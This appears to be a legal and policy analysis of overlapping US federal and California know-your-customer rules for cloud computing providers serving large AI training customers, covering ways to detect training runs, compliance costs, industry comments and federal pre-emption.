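On the same day, the department issued a policy statement on training AI models for parties with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The department warned that existing rules could require a licence if a company knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This could apply to someone selling chips to a foreign cloud company, or to a US person who supported the training even if no chip crossed a border. The statement did not ban Chinese customers from renting chips or create a duty to identify every customer. But a provider that ignored obvious signs of military use would have had trouble claiming ignorance.

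The Remote Access Security Act would go further by amending the main export control statute so that Commerce could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology much as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Senate has acted on it. If the Act became law, Commerce would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to restrict, so the Act alone would not determine which customers a provider must check.

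In a separate measure in January 2026, Commerce began to consider some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition was that the buyer have know-your-customer procedures that would prevent unauthorised remote access. Under this measure, the foreign owner of the chips screens users, rather than an American cloud company. A Chinese developer that can buy such chips also has less reason to rent them abroad.

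These measures give American providers a reason to check some of the customers that the 2024 proposals would have covered. The overlap is greatest for a Chinese developer that wants a large cluster. A careful provider will want to know who owns the company, what it plans to train and whether it works for the military. In one respect, the May 2025 statement is harder to avoid than the proposed identity checks, because it covers training on behalf of a party with headquarters in China. A new Delaware subsidiary might have counted as a US person under the Commerce proposal, but the statement would still cover training done for its Chinese parent.

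The export rules have little effect on other customers. They give a provider little reason to verify the student in Lisbon, and none to ask an American laboratory whether it intends to train a frontier model. A provider would question a French laboratory mainly if it suspected that the laboratory was acting for someone else. When a provider finds a problem, export law requires it to obtain a licence or refuse the work. The provider does not have to report an ordinary training run to Commerce, as the 2024 proposal would have required, or be able to shut the model down, as SB 1047 would have.

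## Could a provider tell who was training a large model?

A cloud company could usually have identified a customer that was openly training a very large model, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips for months. It would have been much harder to identify a customer that hid its purpose, divided the work or rented through someone else. Both 2024 rules depended on cloud companies recognising such customers, but neither included a method for doing so.

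### Asking, inferring and measuring

A cloud company can ask a customer what it plans to do, infer the purpose from the order, or measure what the machines are doing. It can ask and infer before training starts, but it can measure only once the customer is using the machines.

SB 1047 required an operator to assess a prospective customer's intent, so measurement could not have helped with the first assessment. It could have helped when a customer returned, because the operator might have had a record of the customer's previous use.

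The Commerce rule instead depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider could therefore have had to report a training run that it had only inferred. If a foreign AI laboratory orders 60,000 chips in one building for 90 days, the provider can have little doubt that the laboratory is training a large model, even if the order form lists another purpose. An order for 10,000 chips for a year from an unknown company is more ambiguous, because that many chips could either train a model using 10^26 operations or serve a finished one to the public.

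### What a cloud company can see

The contract shows how many chips the customer wants, what type, where and for how long. Billing records show the hours used. A company that runs the data center can also measure the power its machines draw and the volume of traffic between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that frontier training could be recognized by the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed, and the traffic patterns that come from dividing a model among many chips.

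A cloud provider does not normally see a customer's code, training data or model weights, because the customer runs its own software. Confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to keep a customer's work private, could let the customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest, but the customer would have to cooperate.

Billing records are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. A customer that used 10 million H100 chip-hours can have performed at most 7.2 × 10^25 operations, even in the faster 8-bit format, so it cannot have used them to train a model with 10^26 operations. With 100 million chip-hours, it could have performed up to 7.2 × 10^26 operations, or very few if the chips were often idle. Meters that counted clock cycles or similar activity on the chips would narrow that range.

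Even an exact count would include everything a customer did, while both thresholds applied to a single model. A laboratory could use 10^26 operations in total on a hundred failed experiments without ever training a covered model.

### Telling training from other work

Training leaves physical traces because it repeats the same cycle. The chips run a batch of data forward through the model, work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, exchange results and update the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. A finished model needs only the forward step to produce an answer, so training uses about three times as much computation for the same amount of text.

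Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine readings from Nvidia chips reveal when the chips are training a model. They recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as physics simulations or cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from these records could tell whether a run it had not learned from was training, with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other runs.

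That error rate matters when few customers are training models. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers were training, a single check at those rates would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 30 others. The provider could reduce the false alarms by checking repeatedly, or by checking only customers that had rented enough chips to train a large model.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training and then improved the classifier. The improved classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises that were new to it and designed without knowledge of how it worked. It caught between 43 and 87 percent of those designed with that knowledge. It did best when several chips worked together, because traffic between them provided further evidence. In that case it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training.

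These results are encouraging for cloud companies, but the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and training a covered model would have required tens of thousands. The study also assumed that the customer could not control the machine's underlying operating system. Customers who rent whole physical machines often can, and the Commerce proposal covered such rentals. To monitor those customers, a provider would need readings that they could not alter.

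An external power sensor is one option. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to a single H200 chip 10 million times a second. They used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to their classifier. Updates to the model's weights were particularly easy to recognise. A company could hardly fit such a sensor to every chip in a large data centre, but it might check a sample.

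Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a much slower meter on the whole facility would be enough. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. The timing drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency doesn't work. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar that follows the signal as it drifts. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

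At that rate, checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that never trained a large model. Combining a day's readings works better. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined readings still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

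In small experiments, that disguise also meant the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more computing power to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied at a larger scale, a $139 million run would cost roughly $270 million to $510 million. The extra chip-hours would also appear on the customer's bill, making the customer more noticeable to the provider's sales team.

The evidence for facility meters is weaker than it looks from these figures, because all the power data came from a model of a data centre. In that model, one job used nine-tenths of the computing power, unlike in a building shared by hundreds of customers. Other work with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. A cloud company could avoid some of these problems by metering individual racks, since it knows who has rented them.

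Cheap detection could also have changed what "knowledge" meant under the Commerce rule. If a provider already collected chip readings for maintenance and had a large foreign customer with a doubtful story, refusing to analyse the readings might have looked like avoiding the facts. A provider that had seen no warning signs could more easily have defended not running an optional test. A positive result would have shown only that the customer was training a model, so the provider would still have needed to consider the size of the job and what the model might do.

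### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Training a model and running it are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, which is inference, and then adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. If learning from a piece of text takes three times as much computation as generating it, and the developer trains on everything the model generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on only a tenth of it, inference's share rises to 77 percent.

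An honest developer's training run could therefore look mostly like inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested a related pattern by hiding small amounts of training among much more inference. Classifiers that had not been trained on such examples detected only about half of the hidden training. After being trained on other disguises, the classifier detected at least 87 percent. A developer could also generate the attempts on separate machines, perhaps from another provider, which would then see no training.

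Neither text settled how to count those attempts. The Commerce Department's definition of training was broad enough to include them. SB 1047 counted the computing power used to train a model, so an operator could have argued for including or excluding them.

Heavy inference can need as many chips as training, so a provider could mistake one for the other. Developers can improve a model's answers by running more computation for each request. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, as this becomes more effective, the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. The physical signals of the two could also become more alike. A cloud company can still identify its largest customers, but their size will become a weaker clue to what they are doing.

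### Divided work and hidden customers

A developer could divide a training run among several providers, as bank customers once split large deposits to avoid reports. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work arguing that governments could detect this if each cloud company can recognise training on its own machines. Section 22604 would not have applied even then, because no single operator would have supplied enough computing power to train a covered model.

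The federal proposal had a better chance, in theory, of covering a training run divided among providers. It applied to a transaction that "could result" in the training of a large AI model, so a provider that knew it was hosting part of one might have had to report it. But the interim test required a single data centre, which would probably have excluded such a run until Commerce wrote its own conditions.

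A shell company's documents may be genuine, so a provider could verify its registration, address and bank account without learning who would use the chips. SB 1047 did not require providers to ask about ownership, and the Commerce proposal's beneficial-owner test could miss a shell with a corporate parent. Resellers put another contract between the cloud company and the user.

Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services within a year. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider but used Chinese intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through one of them, Yunda Technology, on access to A100 and H100 chips. The business news site Verdict noted that such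 access did not break US rules because nobody exported the chips.

At $2 an hour, $28,000 would have bought 14,000 H100 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. That is one five-thousandth of the threshold in both rules.

Other cases involved machines outside the United States. INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian firm, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* describes four Chinese engineers who carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia, trained a model on about 300 rented servers and took the weights home.

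Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reportedly uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm. It deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had found gaps between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data centre capacity it declared, while Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

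| Case | What the Commerce rule would have shown | What section 22604 would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, through Yunda | The university's identity in the reseller's records, but no training report | Nothing, because the purchase was far too small |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | Nothing, unless a US provider supplied the service | Nothing, because the cluster was too small |
| Engineers in Malaysia | Nothing, unless a US provider supplied the service | Nothing, because the cluster was too small |
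| Alibaba through Megaspeed | Nothing, unless Megaspeed was reselling a US provider's service | At most the name and stated purpose of the direct customer |

The 2024 proposals would therefore have revealed little about the cases that have since caused the most concern in Washington. Commerce addressed overseas data centres directly in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

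The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total at least three times the threshold, even if they were no faster than H100s.

This rule measures capacity, which avoids some of the difficulty of detecting training. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so suppliers and data centres still need to know what customers do with the chips. The rule also covers customers that train models for a restricted company, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns in *New US Export Controls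 Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give a data centre the right to demand this information.

The new rule concerns chips sent abroad, so it appears not to affect rentals from data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could change that, but it had not passed the Senate by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

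### Misuse without a cluster

Someone who wants to use AI for an attack may not need to train a model. They can open an account with a company that offers a finished one and ask it for help. Neither rule would have required that company to question them as a cloud customer, because a ready-made application is not IaaS and an ordinary user rents no part of a cluster. The cloud company that supplied the hardware would see only the AI company's account.

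The AI company can detect this kind of misuse much more easily because it can usually see the requests. A person who downloads a published model and runs it on a few rented chips avoids that check as well. The Commerce proposal's identity rules could have helped investigators trace a foreign customer who did this, but only once an investigation had begun. SB 1047's customer checks would not have applied to so few chips.

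### How much could further checks help?

Supporters of customer checks can answer some of these objections. Beneficial-owner checks make shell companies harder to use, because whoever uses one has to find someone willing to pose as its owner. Under the November 2026 rule, it also matters where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which would cover the corporate owners that the 2024 definition missed.

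Reseller duties would have put Shenzhen University's name in Yunda's files. But a reseller has little reason to investigate a paying customer, and the American provider would mostly have seen the reseller's written procedures. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a supplier to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign it must resolve before selling. This puts more pressure on intermediaries, because those that refuse may lose their supply of chips.

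Providers could also share information to catch training runs split among them. Each would need to report large customers even when their use was well below 10^26 operations, so that someone could add up the totals. This sharing would help only if the developer used the same name or traceable owners each time, and it would expose commercial plans to competitors unless a government body held the data. A more limited bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

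Even an answer that nobody can verify has some value, because a customer that wants to hide its purpose has to lie in writing. The lie gives the provider grounds to end the contract if later use contradicts it, and it gives investigators evidence of intent. Section 22604 did not require customers to tell the truth, so any deterrent would have had to come from the contract or other laws. Under the Commerce proposal, a customer whose lie caused a provider to file a false report might have been liable for helping to mislead the department. That liability would matter to a company with American investors, staff or customers, but much less to a foreign hacker beyond the reach of American courts.

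## Would providers have had to do the same work twice?

A provider covered by both rules would have repeated very little work. The rules overlapped most in requiring details that cloud companies usually collect anyway, such as email addresses and means of payment, and a provider could have collected these once and used them for both. Most of the cost would have come from duties that appeared in only one of the rules.

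### The duties side by side

The table compares what the Commerce rule and SB 1047 would have required for a customer that fell under both.

| Duty | Commerce rule | Section 22604 of SB 1047 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal or business names, address, place of use and, for an organisation, governing jurisdiction | Identity, with no list of details | Similar |
| Payment data | Means and source of payment | Means and source of payment | Same |
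| Contact data | Email and telephone | Email and telephone | Same |
| IP logs | Addresses, dates and times | Addresses, dates and times | Same |
| Beneficial owners | Identify all, verify foreign ones | No duty | Commerce only |
| Business purpose | No duty to ask | Obtain it | SB 1047 only |
| Intent to train | Report training the provider knows of | Assess the customer's intent | Similar |
| Verification | Before opening the account | Implied at first, express for repeated use | Similar |
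| Rechecking | Periodically, according to risk | Before each repeated use | Similar |
| Retention | At least two years after closure or last use | Seven years | Similar |
| Reports | Training report within 15 days | None, but records on request | Commerce only |
| Certification | Every year | None | Commerce only |
| Shutdown | No duty | Keep the capability | SB 1047 only |
| Civil penalty | $250,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | $50,000, then $100,000 | Similar, with different amounts |

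A provider could have complied with both sets of rules. Their record-retention requirements came closest to conflicting, but the federal two-year period was a minimum, so a provider could have kept each record until both periods had ended.

That date would sometimes have been the federal one. The bill did not specify when its seven years began, but the natural starting point is the day the operator made the record. If a customer signed up in January 2026 and closed its account two years later, the federal period would end in January 2030 and the Californian one in January 2033. If the customer kept the account for eight years, the federal period would run until January 2036. For a record made at sign-up, the federal period would end later whenever the account stayed open for more than five years.

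The California and federal duties concerning customers' intent were more similar in practice than on paper. Commerce's proposal did not tell providers to ask customers about training, but their yearly certification would have had to describe how they would detect it. A provider that asked customers about training to comply with SB 1047 could have cited their answers in the federal filing.

### Where the shared wording came from

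SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal list payment details, contact details and IP addresses in nearly the same words. Both lists appear to come from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed three years earlier. SB 1047 follows parts of the order more closely than the Commerce proposal does, even though Commerce was carrying out the order.

| Detail | Trump's order | SB 1047 | Commerce rule |
|---|---|---|---|
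| Customer's bank | "any associated financial institution" | Same words | Omitted |
| Email and telephone | "used to verify a foreign person's identity" | "used to verify the prospective customer's identity" | Listed without this phrase |
| IP addresses | "used for access or administration" | Same words | Same words |
| Reason for the IP log | "related to ongoing verification" | Omitted | Same words |

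The phrases in the first two rows do not appear in Commerce's list, which suggests that California's drafters worked from the order. Commerce had also published its list only nine days before Wiener introduced the bill. No known drafting history confirms this inference.

The differences were trivial for a provider. A form that met the federal requirements would have needed one more line to meet California's, for the name of the customer's bank.

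The borrowed list suits the order's purpose better than the bill's. Card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets can help investigators trace a hacker who rents a cheap server under a false name, but a provider that has negotiated a contract worth over $100 million already knows how the customer pays. California's added question about business purpose would have been more useful for such a customer.

### One laboratory, two procedures

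Suppose a French laboratory with no American office wants to rent 100,000 H100s in one data centre for March and April, and again for September and October. At $2 per chip-hour, each booking costs about $293 million. At 40 percent of peak speed, each booking provides about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a covered model and to meet the interim federal test.

The laboratory applies in January. The provider takes the laboratory's name, payment details and contact details, which both rules require. For Commerce, it also takes the laboratory's address, the jurisdiction that governs it and the names of its beneficial owners. For California, it asks for the business purpose. The provider then verifies the laboratory and its owners before opening the account, as the Commerce rule requires, and section 22604 requires no further verification.

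Next, the provider's staff use the contract to estimate the number of operations and conclude that the laboratory intends to train a very large model. They record that conclusion for California. The same conclusion gives the provider "knowledge" under the Commerce rule, so the provider has to file a training report within 15 days, possibly before the parties sign the contract.

The Department of Commerce estimated that a training report would take 20 minutes on average. That is optimistic for a form that covers four years of a foreign customer's security incidents. The provider would have to get the answers from the customer in Paris, and its lawyers would want to read them before anyone certified that they were complete.

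During the first run, one IP log satisfies both rules. The provider also has to be able to shut down the cluster, which only SB 1047 required, and to answer any follow-up questions from Commerce within 15 days.

Before the second run, section 22604 would have required the provider to validate the laboratory's details and assess its intent again. The proposed federal rule left the timing of rechecks to the provider, which could have scheduled one for the same week. A new booking would also have required a new training report. Even if one contract covered both runs, a careful provider would have filed again, because the form called for the start and completion dates of "the training run", though the provider might have argued that there was only one transaction to report.

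| Stage | Work that serves both rules | Added by the Commerce rule | Added by SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Name, payment and contact details | Address, jurisdiction and owners | Business purpose |
| Checks | Verifying the laboratory | Verifying its foreign owners | Recording its intent |
| First run | Estimating operations and keeping the IP log | Training report and any follow-up | Shutdown capability |
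| Second run | Confirming the laboratory's details | Another training report | Another assessment of intent |
| Afterwards | Storing the records | Yearly certification | Answering the Attorney General |

The additions in the last two columns are uneven. Commerce's were mostly documents to obtain from the customer or send to the federal government, while California's were a short note and an engineering task.

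### Could one programme have satisfied both?

One compliance programme could have met both sets of requirements. Commerce's proposal let providers collect more than its minimum, so a provider could have added California's questions to its federal Customer Identification Program (CIP) and asked them only of customers that rented enough of a large cluster to be covered by SB 1047.

Providers would probably have been wiser to put their California procedures in a separate annex than in the federal CIP. They would have had to notify Commerce of any material change to the CIP, so including the California procedures could have meant notifying Commerce when California changed its requirements. Separate files would also have made it easier to answer a request from California's Attorney General without handing over the passports of a customer's foreign owners. The Commerce proposal required providers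 to prevent third parties from accessing identity records, with an exception for lawful access.

SB 1047's allowance for limiting personal data would not have conflicted with the federal proposal. Subdivision (c) permitted operators to set such limits but did not require it, and it applied only to information that they "would not otherwise collect or retain". A provider that had to identify the French laboratory's owners for Commerce would have collected their names anyway, so the allowance would not have covered those names.

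The allowance would have saved providers little work even when the customer was an American company. To exempt an American laboratory from the federal rule, a provider would have had to establish that all the laboratory's beneficial owners were US persons. The provider could have given California a corporate contact instead of an employee's name, but it would already have collected the owners' names for Commerce.

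The two measures could have conflicted over a requirement that Commerce was only considering. The department asked for comments on whether to make providers delete data from accounts that only Americans owned and used. If a final rule had required this, a provider might have had to erase an American laboratory's details for Commerce while keeping records of the same customer for California for seven years. The requirements would have conflicted only if the deletion duty covered information that the provider also held for another legal reason.

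Under the federal exemption, a provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse would not have needed a CIP, so it would have needed a separate way to collect the identity details that section 22604 required. It would still have had to gather most of those details about the French laboratory for the training report. For an American laboratory, section 22604 might have been the only legal requirement to identify the customer.

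### What did Commerce expect its rule to cost?

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The department spread one-off costs over ten years, using a discount rate of 3 percent for the lower figure and 7 percent for the higher one, so the two are not quite comparable. At 7 percent, the lower figure is $276,633.

Commerce calculated both totals by multiplying the number of companies by staff time and pay. It used $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, after doubling their wages to cover benefits and overheads. It assumed that 20 companies would need to write and run a CIP in the low estimate and 1,837 in the high one.

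| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing the CIP | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Yearly certification | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports from resellers and on training runs | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
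| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171.7 million** |

Commerce expected each new account to take 20 minutes, including verification and record-keeping, at a cost of about $39. With 1,000 new accounts per company each year, the high estimate for these checks is:

1,837 companies × 1,000 accounts × $38.94 ≈ $71.5 million

In the high estimate, updating the CIP cost more than checking customers. Commerce assumed that every company would revise its CIP three times a year and that each revision would take a manager 80 hours and a lawyer 24, for a total of 312 hours a year. According to the department, 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its count had no more than 500 employees. A small hosting company would be unlikely to spend two months of staff time each year rewriting its identity checks, so this part of the high estimate looks inflated.

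Commerce's estimate for the checks could be too low, because the number of accounts is little more than a guess. If the largest cloud companies together opened ten million foreign accounts a year, including free trials, the checks would cost about $389 million at Commerce's rate of about $39 per account. That is more than twice its highest estimate for the whole rule. Large companies would automate most of this work, and if that cut the cost per account to a tenth, the same checks would cost $39 million. But Commerce counted only staff time, so its figures leave out the software, secure storage and outside services that automation needs.

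Two other omissions lowered Commerce's cost estimate. The department counted only new accounts, although providers would also have had to identify existing foreign customers. A company with 500,000 of them would have faced a one-off cost of about $19.5 million at $39 each. It also counted only accounts subject to the rule, which left out the work of confirming that other customers were American.

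BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, emphasized that last problem. It argued that providers would have to investigate all their customers to find the foreign ones, which would mean reading documents in several languages and searching for owners. If a quarter of new customers were foreign and each American took as long to check as each foreigner, the high estimate for checking customers would rise from $71.5 million to $286 million. Checking an American with a verified US payment address might take much less time, but the proposal did not specify whether such evidence would be enough.

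Commerce estimated that it would spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications. But it assumed that two employees would spend an average of ten hours each on every notification, at $102.30 an hour, which comes to about $1 million. The estimate also covered far fewer notifications than 1,837 companies would have sent.

### What would SB 1047 have added to the bill?

At Commerce's figure of $39 per check, repeating identity checks for California would have cost almost nothing. If section 22604 had applied to ten customers a year, American and foreign, and providers had checked each one twice from scratch, the checks would have cost less than $800 a year.

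Writing the policies would also have been cheap. Commerce estimated that a company would need 80 hours of a manager's time, costing $9,440, to develop a CIP. If each of the five companies that Egan and Heim named had spent the same on a separate policy for California, the total would have been $47,200, slightly less than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The larger costs would probably have come from building the shutdown capability, keeping logs and paying for legal review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted the shutdown capability among the bill's "know your customer" requirements, although it doesn't identify anyone. A cloud company can already cut off a customer that stops paying. To cut one off promptly across 100,000 chips, the company would need to know which machines the customer was using and be able to stop them all, including any whose operating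 systems the customer controlled.

The company would also have to prevent accidental or malicious use of the switch. At $2 per chip per hour, the French laboratory's cluster costs $200,000 an hour, so shutting it down by mistake for an hour would waste as much money as about 5,100 of Commerce's identity checks would cost. The laboratory would also lose any training done since its last save. A careful company would test the switch and limit who could use it, which would cost far more than copying a customer's details from one form to another.

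Logging would have added less work, since a provider serving the French laboratory already had to keep the same IP data for Commerce. Most of the extra expense would have come from storing records longer and having a way to retrieve old ones. Lawyers would have had more to do, because the bill left them to work out when computing power was "sufficient" to train a covered model and what counted as a separate use. These costs depended little on the number of customers, so a company with one covered customer would have paid nearly as much as a company with ten.

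### What did the industry say?

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its proposal, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024). One was a joint letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other trade associations. They repeated the objection that attackers would evade identity checks. They also warned that foreign customers might suspect American providers of collecting personal data for the police, and that this could upset the arrangement under which companies send data from the European Union to the United States.

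The associations' most practical complaint was that providers did not readily have the details of customers' training methods and cybersecurity that the training reports required. The letter also asked Commerce to explain how the reporting was compatible with the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts disclosure of customer records without legal process. BSA thought the reports could violate that law and wanted customers to file them directly. Filing by customers would have saved providers much of the work in the French example.

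BSA also asked Commerce to let providers keep records for 90 days instead of two years, open accounts while checks continued, and file certifications only after significant changes. These changes would have reduced costs, but the 90-day period would have made little difference for the few customers covered by SB 1047, because operators would have had to keep those customers' records for seven years anyway.

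Other commenters focused on which duties Commerce should keep. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology supported the exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes but called for minimum standards and a fair process for revoking exemptions. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted a clear account of the threat so that companies could match their checks to it.

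BSA objected less to customer checks for AI than to checks for ordinary cloud services. It told Commerce that AI checks could be important if they focused on the most capable models, and it suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. With that threshold, the industry's preferred federal rule would have been closer to section 22604. A shared threshold would have increased the overlap between the two texts but reduced the total work, because providers would have had fewer borderline cases to assess.

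In California, industry opposed the checks from the start. In March 2024, while the federal comment period was still open, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to "questionable requirements" for cluster operators. A letter that month, apparently from the digital rights group EFF (2024), raised privacy concerns about the personal data operators would collect.

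A coalition letter in August and a request for a veto in September, both published by CCIA (2024), called the identity checks and shutdown duty "intrusive and unreasonable". Both letters objected that operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the legislature had changed that word to "train" by early July. Their objection to collecting personal data was still relevant, but they did not account for the allowance for corporate contacts that the legislature had added in August.

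The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the clearest complaint about duplication in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August. The Chamber called the bill premature and argued that it "would duplicate the federal efforts". In April, it had also signed the joint letter against Commerce's identity checks. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since "federal efforts" could mean voluntary standards or the reports that Biden's order required from developers. But the phrase is too general to count as an objection to two sets of customer checks.

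No known comment or letter specifically objected to overlap between section 22604 and the Commerce rule. The associations' joint letter does not mention SB 1047, but the federal docket has nearly 500 comments, so someone may have raised the point. Commerce stated that its rule duplicated no other federal rules, but this does not rule out overlap with SB 1047, which Wiener had not yet introduced.

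The apparent silence makes sense because the two texts would have covered few of the same customers. A cloud company worried about cost had much more to gain by persuading Commerce to drop the checks on small accounts than by reconciling two forms for a handful of laboratories.

### Where was the burden truly double?

The clearest duplication would have been in the legal analysis of a training run. A provider could have estimated the French laboratory's operations once, but it would then have had to apply two definitions. It would have needed the average market price of cloud computing to check California's $100 million condition. For the interim federal test, it would have needed to know whether the machines were in a single data centre, and later it would have had to apply whatever conditions Commerce published. Both governments could have revised their tests, so lawyers would have had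 to keep reviewing them even if providers used one customer form for both.

Providers would also have faced two enforcement agencies. If a provider accepted a shell company's false details without checking them, Commerce and California's Attorney General could each have investigated the same mistake. California's maximum penalty of $50,000 for a first violation would have been far smaller than the federal one. But a second investigation might have cost the provider more than $50,000, since it would have needed lawyers who could answer both governments without contradicting themselves.

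The other requirements did not overlap. Only the Commerce rule would have required providers to trace beneficial owners, supervise foreign resellers and file certifications, and only SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability. A small hosting company with no large cluster would have had no duties under section 22604 of SB 1047, so all its extra work would have come from the Commerce rule.

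## Could both rules lawfully have applied to the same provider?

Both rules could probably have lawfully applied to the same provider. A provider could have obeyed both section 22604 of SB 1047 and the Commerce rule, and no federal statute clearly barred California from adding its own customer checks. But California might not have been able to regulate clusters in other states, and both texts would have required cloud companies to give customer records to a government without the subpoena or court order that federal privacy law usually requires. No court ruled on either text, so any answer has to rest on cases about other laws.

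### What the two texts provided

Section 22608 of SB 1047 added the bill's duties to those under other laws, so identifying a customer for Commerce would not have excused a cluster operator from California's checks. Under section 22609, the bill did not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law anyway, so the clause mainly meant that a court should set aside only the conflicting duty.

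A 1999 executive order requires federal agencies to consider whether a new rule would affect the states' powers, and to consult state officials before overriding state law. The Department of Commerce stated that its proposal had no federalism implications requiring such an assessment. This suggests that the department did not plan to displace state law, but it said so before Wiener introduced SB 1047. It also wrote that the rule would not pre-empt tribal law, but did not say the same about state law.

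The Commerce Department's proposed rule could not override state law because it was not final. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the two would have conflicted only if Commerce had also issued a final rule.

SB 1047 excused developers, but not cluster operators, from requirements that strictly conflicted with a federal contract. If the US Department of Energy had rented a large enough cluster, the cloud company would have had to record the department's purpose and open its records to California's Attorney General. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, though they can apply ordinary laws to its contractors. A cloud company whose federal contract required secrecy would have had to rely on section 22609.

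### Did federal law leave room for California?

Congress can override state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* describes two kinds of implied pre-emption. Field pre-emption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state rules. Conflict pre-emption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts presume that federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress clearly intended otherwise.

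Express pre-emption is the easiest kind to rule out, because neither the emergency-powers law behind the Commerce proposal nor the proposal itself contains a clause that stops states from requiring customer checks.

The best precedent for a field argument is *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania had required foreigners to register with the state and carry a card, and Congress then set up a national registration system. The Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court confirmed that states cannot add their own rules on registering foreigners, even rules that complement federal law. A challenger could have argued that Commerce was creating a similar national system for foreign cloud customers.

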